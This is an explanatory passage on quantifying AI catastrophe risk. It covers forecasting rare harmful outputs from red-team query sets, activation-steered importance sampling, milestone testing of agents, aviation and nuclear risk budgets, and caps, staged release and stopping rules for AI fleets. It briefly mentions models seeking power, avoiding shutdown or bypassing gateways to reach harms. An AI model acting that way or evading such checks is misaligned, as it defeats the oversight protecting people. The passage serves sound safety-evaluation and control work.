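1. Draw a sample of m test queries and estimate the elicitation probability p of each. For a specific harmful sentence, the model's own output probabilities give p directly. For a broader behaviour, testers sample many answers and count.
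2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it. In a test of 1,000 queries, these scores cover roughly the top 1%.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, and convert this score back into a probability. This is the forecast for the most dangerous query in a deployment with n queries.

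The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution. The researchers assume the Gumbel type, which makes the relationship in step 3 approximately linear.

Suppose the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ for the top 1% of queries and 10⁻⁴ for the top 0.1%. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, and on this line it falls to two thirds of its previous value with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

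| Number of queries | Forecast for the most dangerous query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have shown no harm. Yet a deployment with a million queries is forecast to include one query that leads to a harmful answer about once in 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100, 500 or 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models from which Anthropic had trained them.

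The forecast was within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time, and its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These large errors mostly involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute difference between the forecast and the true value was below two percentage points. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

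In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were more accurate there, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with an average absolute error of 5 percentage points. But a model's answers to these questions may differ from what it would do as an agent.

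A developer can't use these forecasts as upper bounds, because their 34% error rate is far above the 5% that a 95% confidence limit allows. Even with a perfect fit, the forecast for n queries is the level that one query in n exceeds, so there is a 63% chance that at least one of n random queries exceeds it. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer would have to use the forecast for a deployment about 20 times as large.

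The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that users may apply a model in new ways and that attackers may adapt their queries to it. They suggest repeating the forecasts during deployment with recent queries. In their experiments, deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would extend the line over six orders of magnitude.

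### Estimating the risk of a single query

The forecasts require an elicitation probability for each test query, which takes many samples to measure if harmful answers are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) developed a method that needs fewer samples, using importance sampling. They change the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample answers from this unsafe version, and correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, they count that answer as one thousandth of a harmful answer.

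The researchers first sampled five open models' answers to 313 harmful requests, 10,000 times per request. The table compares the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer with the share for which the model's most likely answer was harmful.

| Model | One most likely answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
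| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a harm probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinarily sampled answers would have only a 5% chance of including any harm.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to draw out harm. For Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but one rewording raised it to 19%. A very low estimate for one query is therefore not evidence that similar queries are safe.

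Angell and colleagues also used the estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The split was random, so different wordings of the same request could fall in both groups. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm, and the researchers tested it only on single answers from models that do not reason before answering. Its estimates are also difficult to check when harms are very rare. Finding no harm in 10,000 ordinary answers limits the true probability only to about three in 10,000, so it cannot confirm an estimate of one in a billion. If the unsafe version hardly ever produces some type of harm that the original can produce, the estimate will usually be too low.

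Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, not an unsafe version, and regularly shift their effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to become harmful. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score such estimators that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. That would suit safety decisions, where underestimates are usually more dangerous.

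Provoking failures may be dangerous if an agent can affect the outside world. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) raises this concern about importance sampling and related methods. It proposes instead training agents so that their worst results on a small set of tasks better predict their worst results on a larger set. The forecasts use the method of Jones and colleagues.

### Evidence for tasks with several stages

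Some harms require an agent to succeed at several steps in a row. For these harms, testers can start the agent at each step separately, which may take far fewer trials than testing the whole task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* calculates how many clean trials are needed if the agent has B attempts to complete a task with k milestones.

Recall that if failures erase all progress, the chance of completing the task is at most about B times the product of the k success probabilities. Suppose testers divide n trials equally among the milestones and the agent fails every one. At 95% confidence, the product is then largest when each success probability is about 3/n. The total risk is therefore at most B(3/n)ᵏ, and keeping it below R requires about

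n = 3 × (B/R)^(1/k)

With one milestone, this is the earlier formula 3N/R, with attempts in place of episodes. The number of trials grows much more slowly when there are more milestones, because several unlikely successes have to follow one another.

If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it has many chances to pass each milestone, so the required number of trials is again proportional to B. The paper compares the two cases for four milestones, a million attempts, a total risk of 0.01% and 97.5% confidence. About 1,200 clean trials are enough if failures erase all progress, compared with 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. Testing only the complete task, as a single pass-or-fail step, would take about 37 billion trials.

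*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* also reanalyses a published evaluation of Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra. Each model had failed all ten runs at each of four milestones in a task that involved implementing a research paper. At 97.5% confidence, the most dangerous case consistent with these results is a success probability of about 8.8% at each milestone, so the chance of four successes in a row is about one in 16,600. If failures erase all progress, the upper bound on the risk of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, the bound stays below 1% for only ten attempts.

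These results assume that the agent can't skip milestones or find another route, and that its chance of success at each milestone is never higher in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before. A prepared starting point may be harder for the agent than one it reached itself, where it has its own notes and files, and the test provides no evidence on whether it is.

A common cause can remove most of the benefit of testing the milestones separately. Suppose the agent sometimes finds a strategy that makes it succeed at every milestone, and otherwise fails at all of them. The 40 clean trials then show only that it finds this strategy in at most 8.8% of its runs, so its chance of completing the whole task in a single run could be as high as 8.8%, rather than one in 16,600.

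## From an acceptable total risk to a bound per action

A regulator can also start from an acceptable total risk and divide it by the exposure to find the bound that each action has to meet. The best-known result of such a calculation is aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for airplane manufacturers, the limit goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British aviation authority reasoned in three steps:

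1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Roughly 10% of them resulted from the design of the airplane's systems. Such accidents should therefore happen less than once per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
3. An airplane has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions. If each gets an equal share of the 10⁻⁷, its limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

A failure condition is a state that one or more failures cause, such as the loss of all electrical power. It is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane.

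The third step was a shortcut. During Concorde's certification, the authority found it onerous to analyse every hazard and show that their combined probability stayed below 10⁻⁷, so it assumed there were 100 hazards instead of counting them. By the union bound, 100 hazards at 10⁻⁹ each add up to at most 10⁻⁷. But an airplane with 300 hazards could reach 3 × 10⁻⁷ even if each one met its limit. AI developers face the same problem if they divide a risk budget among the types of failure they know about and their list is too short.

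The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and still uses the same values. Less severe conditions have higher limits, about 10⁻⁷ per hour for those that could kill or seriously injure a few people and about 10⁻⁵ per hour for those that could cause physical distress and perhaps injuries. This scale is a simple version of the societal risk curve that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for AI.

### Conditions attached to the figure

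To get an airplane certified, a manufacturer must do more than calculate a probability of catastrophic failure below 10⁻⁹. With narrow exceptions, the FAA does not accept a design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is. Manufacturers have to assume that any one part can fail during any flight.

The FAA also counts a set of failures as one failure if nobody can show that they are independent. If AI regulators adopted this definition, two safeguards that run on the same model would count as one until their developer had shown that they fail independently. Until then, the developer could not multiply the safeguards' failure rates to reach a very small number.

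An estimate of 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur. The FAA wants the numbers to supplement engineering judgement and states that they are not its goals or expectations for accident rates. The numbers apply only to hazards that engineers can control statistically, such as worn parts with known failure rates.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the binding rule behind the circular, added a requirement covering catastrophes that need two failures, at least one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. In the circular's example, a hidden failure is present 0.4% of the time. A second failure, with a probability of 2.5 in ten million per flight, would then cause a catastrophe. The probability of both is 0.004 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in a billion. The design still does not comply, because the hidden failure may be present at most 0.1%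 of the time. Without this requirement, a manufacturer could compensate for a poorly monitored backup with a very reliable main system, and the airplane would often fly with no working backup.

### An average over the whole fleet

The limit applies to the average probability per flight hour. The FAA defines this as the expected number of times a failure condition occurs over the entire operating life of all airplanes of one type, divided by their total flight hours. The average therefore already accounts for the number of airplanes and their years of service.

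Suppose a manufacturer builds 1,000 airplanes of one type and each flies for 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. A failure condition at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would then be expected to occur 0.06 times. It will probably never happen to any of these airplanes, which is what the FAA means by "extremely improbable". But 100 such conditions together would be expected to occur six times. According to the FAA, airplane systems have remained acceptably safe in service under a combination of fail-safe design, engineering judgement and numerical limits, so that record does not show that the numerical limits would be enough by themselves.

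An average per hour can also hide a risk concentrated in one part of a flight. Suppose a failure can happen only during landing, with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. On a ten-hour flight, the average would be 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the limit. For such failures, the FAA tells manufacturers to divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight is. The result is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is above the limit.

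The same adjustment would help with the control-unit mismatch Yu and colleagues describe, in which harmless actions dilute an agent's harm rate per action.

### Core damage in nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulators often set their targets per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. A 2024 safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cites objectives for core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for existing plants and 10⁻⁵ for future ones. Core damage means that the fuel overheats or melts.

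GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, reports that 415 reactors are in operation worldwide. If all of them exactly met the objective for existing plants, they would have on average 415 × 10⁻⁴, or about 0.04, core damage events a year, which is one every 24 years. With the objective for future plants, it would be one every 240 years. The textbook *Nuclear Safety* gives a similar calculation for an earlier risk study, which estimated the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 reactor-years. With roughly 500 reactors, that meant one core melt every 40 years on average.

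We can compare these figures with past accidents. The IAEA's *Age Distribution* lists the number of operating reactors of each age. Multiplying each age by its number of reactors and adding the results gives about 13,500 reactor-years, for which the objective of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year allows 1.35 core damage events. This total leaves out closed reactors, including those that had the worst accidents. If closed reactors also ran for 13,500 reactor-years, the total would be 27,000 and the objective would allow 2.7 events.

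Three accidents destroyed or melted the cores of five reactors: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The number of accidents is close to the 2.7 that the objective allows. The number of damaged reactors is higher, but the three at Fukushima were not independent, because the same earthquake and tsunami struck all of them. Under the objective for future plants, 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, we would expect only 0.27 events in 27,000 reactor-years, so the past fleet as a whole almost certainly did not meet it.

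This comparison is rough and doesn't test how safe today's reactors are. Many of the reactors were designed before such objectives existed. According to slides by the engineer Proske, the US regulator named a target of 10⁻⁴ per year in 1982, three years after Three Mile Island.

A calculated frequency can also be too low because the analysis leaves something out. The IAEA warns that conclusions about a plant's risk may be biased if the analysis omits a significant contribution, such as external hazards or periods when the reactor is shut down. It therefore recommends comparing a plant with its target only after analysing all hazards and operating states, unless there is other evidence that the missing ones are unimportant. A harm bound for an AI system would need to be equally complete before anyone could compare it with a limit on total risk.

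### A budget for an AI fleet

Suppose a regulator accepts a 1% chance that an AI fleet causes a catastrophe within ten years. The fleet has a million copies, and each takes 1,000 actions a day. The total number of actions is

10 × 365 × 1,000,000 × 1,000 = 3.65 × 10¹²

By the union bound, the fleet stays within the budget if the probability of catastrophe per action is at most

0.01 / (3.65 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵

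or about one in 365 trillion. If the bound is history-conditional, this limit rises by only 0.5%.

This fleet takes a billion actions a day, so a bound of one in a billion per action would allow one expected catastrophe per day, even though the bound might sound as strict as the one in aviation. At that rate, the fleet would use up its ten-year budget in about 14 minutes.

The table shows how the answer depends on each input.

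| Change to the example | Total actions | Bound per action |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.65 × 10¹² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Total risk of 10% | 3.65 × 10¹² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Total risk of 0.01% | 3.65 × 10¹² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| One year instead of ten | 3.65 × 10¹¹ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10,000 copies | 3.65 × 10¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1 billion copies | 3.65 × 10¹⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 10 actions a day | 3.65 × 10¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ |
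| 100,000 actions a day | 3.65 × 10¹⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Number of copies doubles every year | 3.73 × 10¹⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

A tenfold change in any input changes the bound tenfold, but some inputs are harder to predict than others. A regulator chooses the total risk and the period, while the number of copies and their activity depend on demand. In the last row, the fleet starts with a million copies and doubles every year, so it takes about 100 times as many actions as a fleet of constant size, half of them in the tenth year. A developer who calculated the bound from the initial fleet would therefore allow a total of about 100% instead of 1%.

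As the rule of three implies, testing alone cannot confirm any of these bounds.

The budget is much easier to meet for limited harms, where the relevant total is the expected number of incidents. Suppose the harm is a lost file and the operator can compensate for 100 of them a day. With a billion actions a day, the bound on the probability that an action loses a file is then one in ten million.

### When few actions can cause the harm

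Most of an agent's actions, such as reading a public web page, may be unable to cause the catastrophe. If the catastrophe can only happen through an order to a DNA synthesis company, for example, the developer can divide the risk budget by the number of orders instead of the number of actions.

| Share of actions that can cause the harm | Number in ten years | Bound for each of them |
|---|---|---|
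| All | 3.65 × 10¹² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.65 × 10⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.65 × 10⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,650 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

If one action in a million is dangerous, each dangerous action needs a bound of about one in 365 million. That is still strict, but a million times looser than the previous bound.

This is valid only if the other actions cannot cause the harm, not if they are merely very unlikely to. Suppose the developer reserves half the budget for the other actions, in case an agent finds another route to the harm. There are still almost 3.65 × 10¹² of them, so each would need a bound of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is stricter than the original one.

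The developer therefore needs a reason that covers all the other actions at once. For example, the agents may have no password for the ordering system, and no network connection to it except through one checked gateway. Any doubt about this barrier counts only once towards the probability of catastrophe, because whether the barrier has a flaw is a fixed fact. If there is a 0.1% chance that it does, a risk of 0.9% remains in the budget for the orders. With 3.65 million orders, each can have a risk of up to 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, almost as much as if the barrier were certain to work.

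The developer must also consider harms that take several actions. In the earlier example, an agent reads a private file and later emails it to an outsider. Reading the file does no damage by itself. If every such leak must end with an outgoing message, the developer can count only outgoing messages, but the bound for each message must then hold whatever the agent has already read.

### Dividing the budget unequally

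The calculations so far give every action in a class the same share of the budget. This is simple, but it leaves part of the budget unused if some activities need much less than their share. Suppose an agent does ten kinds of job and its operator accepts a total risk of 1% a year. With equal shares, each kind gets 0.1%. Nine of them have a certified risk of 0.01% each, while the tenth, database migration, has a risk of 0.5%. The operator would have to give up the migrations, although all ten kinds together have a risk of at most 0.59%.

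Engineers who plan vehicle routes use the term "risk allocation" for the alternative. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, explain it with a racing driver who must keep the probability of a crash below 0.1% over the whole race. Going close to the wall saves time in a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver leaves a narrow margin in the corners and a wide one elsewhere, rather than the same margin everywhere.

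Their method, called iterative risk allocation, finds such a division automatically:

1. Divide the total risk equally among all time steps.
2. Turn each step's share into a safety margin, and find the best route that respects all the margins.
3. Find the steps where the route stays clear of the margin. Their actual risk is lower than their share, so reduce the share part of the way towards the actual risk.
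4. Divide the freed risk equally among the steps where the route touches the margin. Their margins become narrower.
5. Plan the route again, and repeat until it hardly improves.

Ono and Williams applied this to an underwater vehicle that maps the sea floor off California. The vehicle should stay as close to the floor as possible, with at most a 5% chance of hitting it over 20 time steps.

Suppose a smaller mission has four steps and an acceptable total risk of 1%. Three steps cross deep water, with an actual risk of 0.01% each, and the fourth crosses a ridge. In each round, the method halves the gap between each deep-water step's share of the acceptable risk and its actual risk.

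| | Each deep-water step | Ridge step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25% | 0.25% | 1% |
| After one round | 0.13% | 0.61% | 1% |
| After two rounds | 0.07% | 0.79% | 1% |
| After many rounds | 0.01% | 0.97% | 1% |

If the vehicle's depth varies randomly around the planned depth with a standard deviation of 10 metres, a share of 0.25% requires a margin of about 28 metres, while a share of 0.97% requires only 23 metres. The vehicle can therefore pass 5 metres closer to the ridge without increasing the total risk. The deep-water margins grow to 37 metres, but the vehicle has plenty of room there.

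No round makes the planned route worse, but the method may stop at a division of the budget that is not the best. Some shares can be zero. A vehicle moving in two dimensions can avoid a box-shaped obstacle by staying beyond one of its four sides, and *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) proves that the other three sides then need no share of the budget. Engineers still use risk allocation, and *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) adjusts the shares while the system is running.

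### What unequal shares cannot fix

Any division of the total risk is valid as long as the shares add up to no more than the total. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) prove this with the union bound in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*. However, some of the budget may remain unused. In the worst case, all N failures always coincide, and with equal shares the true risk is only 1/N of the budget. A budget of 1% for 100 steps would then give a true risk of 0.01%.

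Ono and colleagues consider this case unusual for vehicles, because a collision at one time step does not usually imply a collision at another. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020), however, finds that in power grids the union bound remains noticeably too cautious even with the best possible shares.

AI copies with the same weights may be closer to the worst case. Moving shares of the budget between copies would not recover the unused part, but separately bounding the probability of a shared flaw would.

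Very unequal shares also make the total sensitive to a single mistake. Suppose ten activities have a total budget of 1%, and one estimate is too low by a factor of three. With equal shares, the true total is 1.2%. If one activity has 0.91% of the budget and its estimate is the one that is too low, the true total is 2.8%. The IAEA's design requirements address this danger by requiring a balanced plant, in which no feature makes a disproportionately large or very uncertain contribution to the overall risk.

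Within that limit, the IAEA allows some flexibility. If a safety system misses its own reliability target, the plant's design may still be acceptable as long as it meets the higher-level targets, such as the one for core damage. The operator should nevertheless check whether it can reasonably improve that system. AI regulators could use a similar rule, with a fixed limit for the fleet and adjustable limits for individual activities.

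### Who should choose the total

The 1% in the example is arbitrary, and for the worst catastrophes it would be far above what other industries accept. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 10⁻⁶ as broadly acceptable. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, a 1% chance over ten years gives each person a risk of death of about 10⁻³ a year, which is ten times the upper figure and 1,000 times the lower one. To meet the lower figure, the total risk over ten years could be at most 0.001%, which would require a bound of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ per action in the example fleet.

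The same 1% would be negligible for a much smaller harm. If the harm killed one random person in a population of ten million, each person's risk would be about one in ten billion a year. A regulator therefore needs a separate acceptable total risk for each level of severity.

The aviation and nuclear figures rest on different grounds. The British authority started from the existing rate of severe accidents, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe that has never happened. A limit on each person's risk of death needs no accident record, so it is easier to apply to AI. But under such a limit, the death of all humanity counts as no worse than the same number of separate deaths, and people who also care about future generations would want a lower limit.

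AI developers mostly do not use limits of either kind. Sixteen of them signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks with thresholds that trigger protective measures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes these thresholds as largely qualitative or based on a model's capabilities. A typical threshold is met when a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that sets its thresholds by how far a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a threat scenario.

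Developers can test whether a model reaches a capability threshold before they release it. But capability thresholds do not limit the total risk, because a model reaches the same threshold whether it runs in ten copies or ten million. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points to recent proposals that would combine capability thresholds with quantitative risk tiers and models of how harm could occur. These models of harm could include the number of copies.

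Many AI organisations instead judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the difference from a chosen baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticises the inconsistent choice of baselines, which include human performance. Marginal risks also accumulate if the baseline moves with each release. Suppose developers may release any model that raises the yearly probability of a catastrophe by at most 0.1 percentage points over the models already available. After 20 such releases, the probability could be two percentage points higher, although every release met the limit.

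A limit for each developer has a similar weakness. If five developers each have a budget of 1%, the combined risk can be as high as 5%. The FAA has the same problem, because its goal covers all transport airplanes but it assesses each type separately. The number of airplane types grows slowly, but anyone with a model's weights can start a new AI fleet within days.

These problems are a strong reason for public authorities, not developers, to set the total and divide it. A developer profits from a larger fleet, while many of the people at risk are not its customers and cannot refuse the risk. In nuclear power, governments use different numerical values for acceptable risk, and some treat them as strict limits while others treat them as goals. Letting each country choose works less well for an AI catastrophe that would cross borders. If ten countries each allowed their own developers a total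 of 1%, people everywhere could face a risk of up to 10%.

### Can a precise number mislead?

Even in aviation, with decades of data on many parts, engineers do not know risks as precisely as a figure such as 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ suggests. The FAA notes that component failure rates are usually not precise enough for accurate estimates. It therefore expresses its limits as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ and may accept a result up to three times higher. It does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. When a manufacturer can't validate an important assumption, it should add an extra safety margin or show that the conclusion does not depend on that assumption.

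AI developers face much larger uncertainties. In the example, a 1% chance that the world model is wrong would use up the whole budget, no matter how tight the bound per action is.

A more realistic budget would reserve part of the 1% for errors in the world model. If a regulator allotted 0.5% to model errors and 0.5% to actions, the bound per action would fall only from 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The limit on model errors would be harder to meet, because the developer would have to justify 99.5% confidence that the model has no serious error. If nobody can justify that confidence, no bound per action can keep the total below 1%.

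Leaving out the numbers also causes problems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* argues that phrases like "meaningful uplift" name the right concern but are too vague to enforce consistently. Two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both claim to comply. With a number, outsiders can at least check the calculation and see which assumption matters most.

Numbers are also more reliable for making comparisons than for setting absolute limits. According to the IAEA, analysts who only want to find the largest contributions to a plant's risk, or choose between designs, may not need a target. An error that affects all the estimates equally does not change their ranking. The example budget is useful for comparisons even if every input is wrong by a factor of ten. Restricting the harm to one action in a million relaxes the required bound by a factor of a million, far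 more than a developer could gain by refining any of the other estimates.

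## Limiting exposure and stopping a fleet during operation

The example fleet of a million copies needs a bound of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ per action to keep its ten-year risk of catastrophe at 1%. Suppose its developer can only certify a bound of one in a trillion per action. Over 3.65 trillion actions, the bounds add up to 3.65, so the certificate places no limit on the probability of catastrophe. If nobody can certify a lower bound, the operator has to change how the fleet runs.

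### Caps on exposure

If the bound on harm is one in a trillion per action, a 1% risk budget allows ten billion actions, which is 1/365 of the plan. The operator can reduce the number of actions to that level in several ways.

| Cap | Copies | Days | Hazardous actions per copy per day | Sum of the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 3,650 | 1,000 | 3.65 |
| Fewer copies | 2,739 | 3,650 | 1,000 | 1% |
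| Shorter operation | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Fewer hazardous actions | 1,000,000 | 3,650 | 2.7 | 1% |
| All three | 100,000 | 365 | 273 | 1% |

Capping hazardous actions gives up the least value if the agents' other actions are useful and cannot cause the harm. A cap on copies or daily actions also needs an end date, because a fleet of 2,739 copies that continues after ten years adds another 0.1 percentage points to the cumulative harm bound each year.

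Caps on exposure reduce the sum of the bounds proportionally, but not necessarily the risk from a persistent flaw in the model, since a single flawed copy may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a small part of the fleet and expands the release only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a new version has a 1% chance of having a flaw that makes every copy delete a customer's file on its first day.

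| Share of the fleet running the new version | Files lost if the flaw exists | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Starting with 1% of the fleet reduces the expected loss by a factor of 100, provided the operator notices the problem before expanding. The probability of any harm is still 1%.

Many flaws take longer to appear. The next table shows the chance that a flaw causes at least one harm during each stage if the 1% and 10% stages last a week each.

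| Harm rate per copy per day | 1% stage | 10% stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.7% | 7% |

A flaw in the last row would probably reach the whole fleet, where it would cause one harm every ten days on average. Staged release therefore protects best against flaws that would quickly do a lot of damage.

A staged rollout can also help with flaws that depend on running time, such as the Boeing 787's counter overflow after 248 days. Copies from the 1% stage would reach day 248 a week before those from the 10% stage and two weeks before the rest, which leaves time to restart the others. Staging would give no such warning of a flaw that depends on the calendar date, because the flaw would appear in every copy at once.

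A small share of copies can carry a large share of the danger, because one agent with access to a payment system could do great damage alone. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore lists other limits for a trial stage, including which users, tools and data the new version can reach, how many tool calls it can make and how long it can run. The version must not change itself during the trial, since the operator would then be monitoring a different system from the one that passed the audit.

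Staged release is standard for ordinary software, but *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that there has been little formal work on using it for machine-learning models whose input data are changing. A new version may look better or worse than the old one only because the data changed during the comparison.

### Stopping after the first harm

If an operator stops the whole fleet after the first detected harm, the total consists of that harm, any earlier ones that nobody noticed, and any later ones that occur before the fleet has stopped.

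Suppose a fleet runs ten million episodes a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk of losing a file. On average, it loses ten files a day, or 3,650 a year. If staff notice every loss and the fleet stops an hour after the first, the expected total loss is 1 + 10/24, or about 1.4 files. If the fleet stops a day after the first loss, the expected total is 11.

This calculation assumes that the risk stays at one in a million after the first harm, which requires a history-conditional bound. In the earlier example of an unknown failure rate, an early harm makes it almost certain that the true rate is the high one, one in 10,000. The fleet would then lose about 42 more files within the hour.

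The table compares four kinds of harm that all cause an average of 3,650 losses a year if the fleet never stops.

| Kind of harm | Expected losses in a year if the fleet stops an hour after the first detected harm |
|---|---|
| Separate losses, all visible | 1.4 |
| Separate losses, of which staff notice 1% | about 100 |
| Separate losses that nobody can notice | 3,650 |
| An event that occurs about once in 274 years and makes a million copies fail at once | about 3,640 |

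Stopping hardly helps in the last row because all the damage happens before anyone can react. It only prevents a second such event in the same year.

Stopping the fleet after a catastrophe doesn't help if the catastrophe is irreversible. If each episode has a one-in-a-trillion risk of catastrophe, the yearly probability is about 0.4% with or without the stopping rule. Nagaraj and Lee assume that nothing can intercept an irreversible action, and prove that the probability of an irreversible failure of the whole system is then the same under every policy of monitoring and intervention during operation.

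An operator can lower the risk further if it can see dangerous attempts before one succeeds. Suppose a gateway blocks 99% of attempts to order a dangerous DNA sequence, and its misses are independent. If the agents continue after each blocked attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 63%. If the first blocked attempt stops the whole fleet immediately, a catastrophe can happen only if the first attempt gets through, which has a 1% chance.

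A stopping rule has little effect if the operator restarts the fleet without finding the cause. Stopping may also be dangerous, as when Waymo's stationary cars blocked emergency vehicles, so the operator needs to define in advance how the fleet can stop safely. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* requires trials of a new version to have an explicit stop condition and someone with explicit authority to stop them.

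Aviation regulators sometimes let airplanes keep flying for a limited time after finding a defect. According to *Reaction time evaluation for events governed by wear out processes*, a set of slides on European guidance, the time allowed for a repair should limit the extra risk to a small fraction of the airplane's life. If a defect raises the risk of a catastrophic failure from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, the airplane accumulates as much of this risk in 600 hours as it should have in a life of 60,000 hours.

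### Risk budgets during operation

An operator can also treat the acceptable total risk as a balance and deduct each action's bound before the action runs. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes such a system, which deducts a "risk toll" for every action with outside effects. If the toll exceeds the remaining balance, the system blocks the action, replaces it with a safe default or asks a human for approval.

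Suppose the balance starts at 1%, each action's bound is subtracted from it, and no action may run if its bound is larger than what is left. The bounds of all the actions taken then always add up to at most 1%. If the bounds are history-conditional, the expected number of harms is at most 0.01 and the probability of any harm is at most 1%, even if the agent chooses later actions in response to earlier results. Risk left unused in one month remains available later, unlike under a fixed division made before deployment.

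If people approve further actions after the balance reaches zero, the risk of those actions is in addition to the 1%, because human approval does not refill the balance.

*CENTRY* uses the word "budget" for a limit on the current level of risk. Its three components of risk are an AI system's datasets, hardware and models, and δ is the acceptable probability that any of them exceeds its limit during the next T steps. By the union bound, the operator can divide δ equally, so that each component has a probability of at most

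δ/(3T)

of exceeding its limit at each step. With δ = 1% and 1,000 steps, this is one in 300,000.

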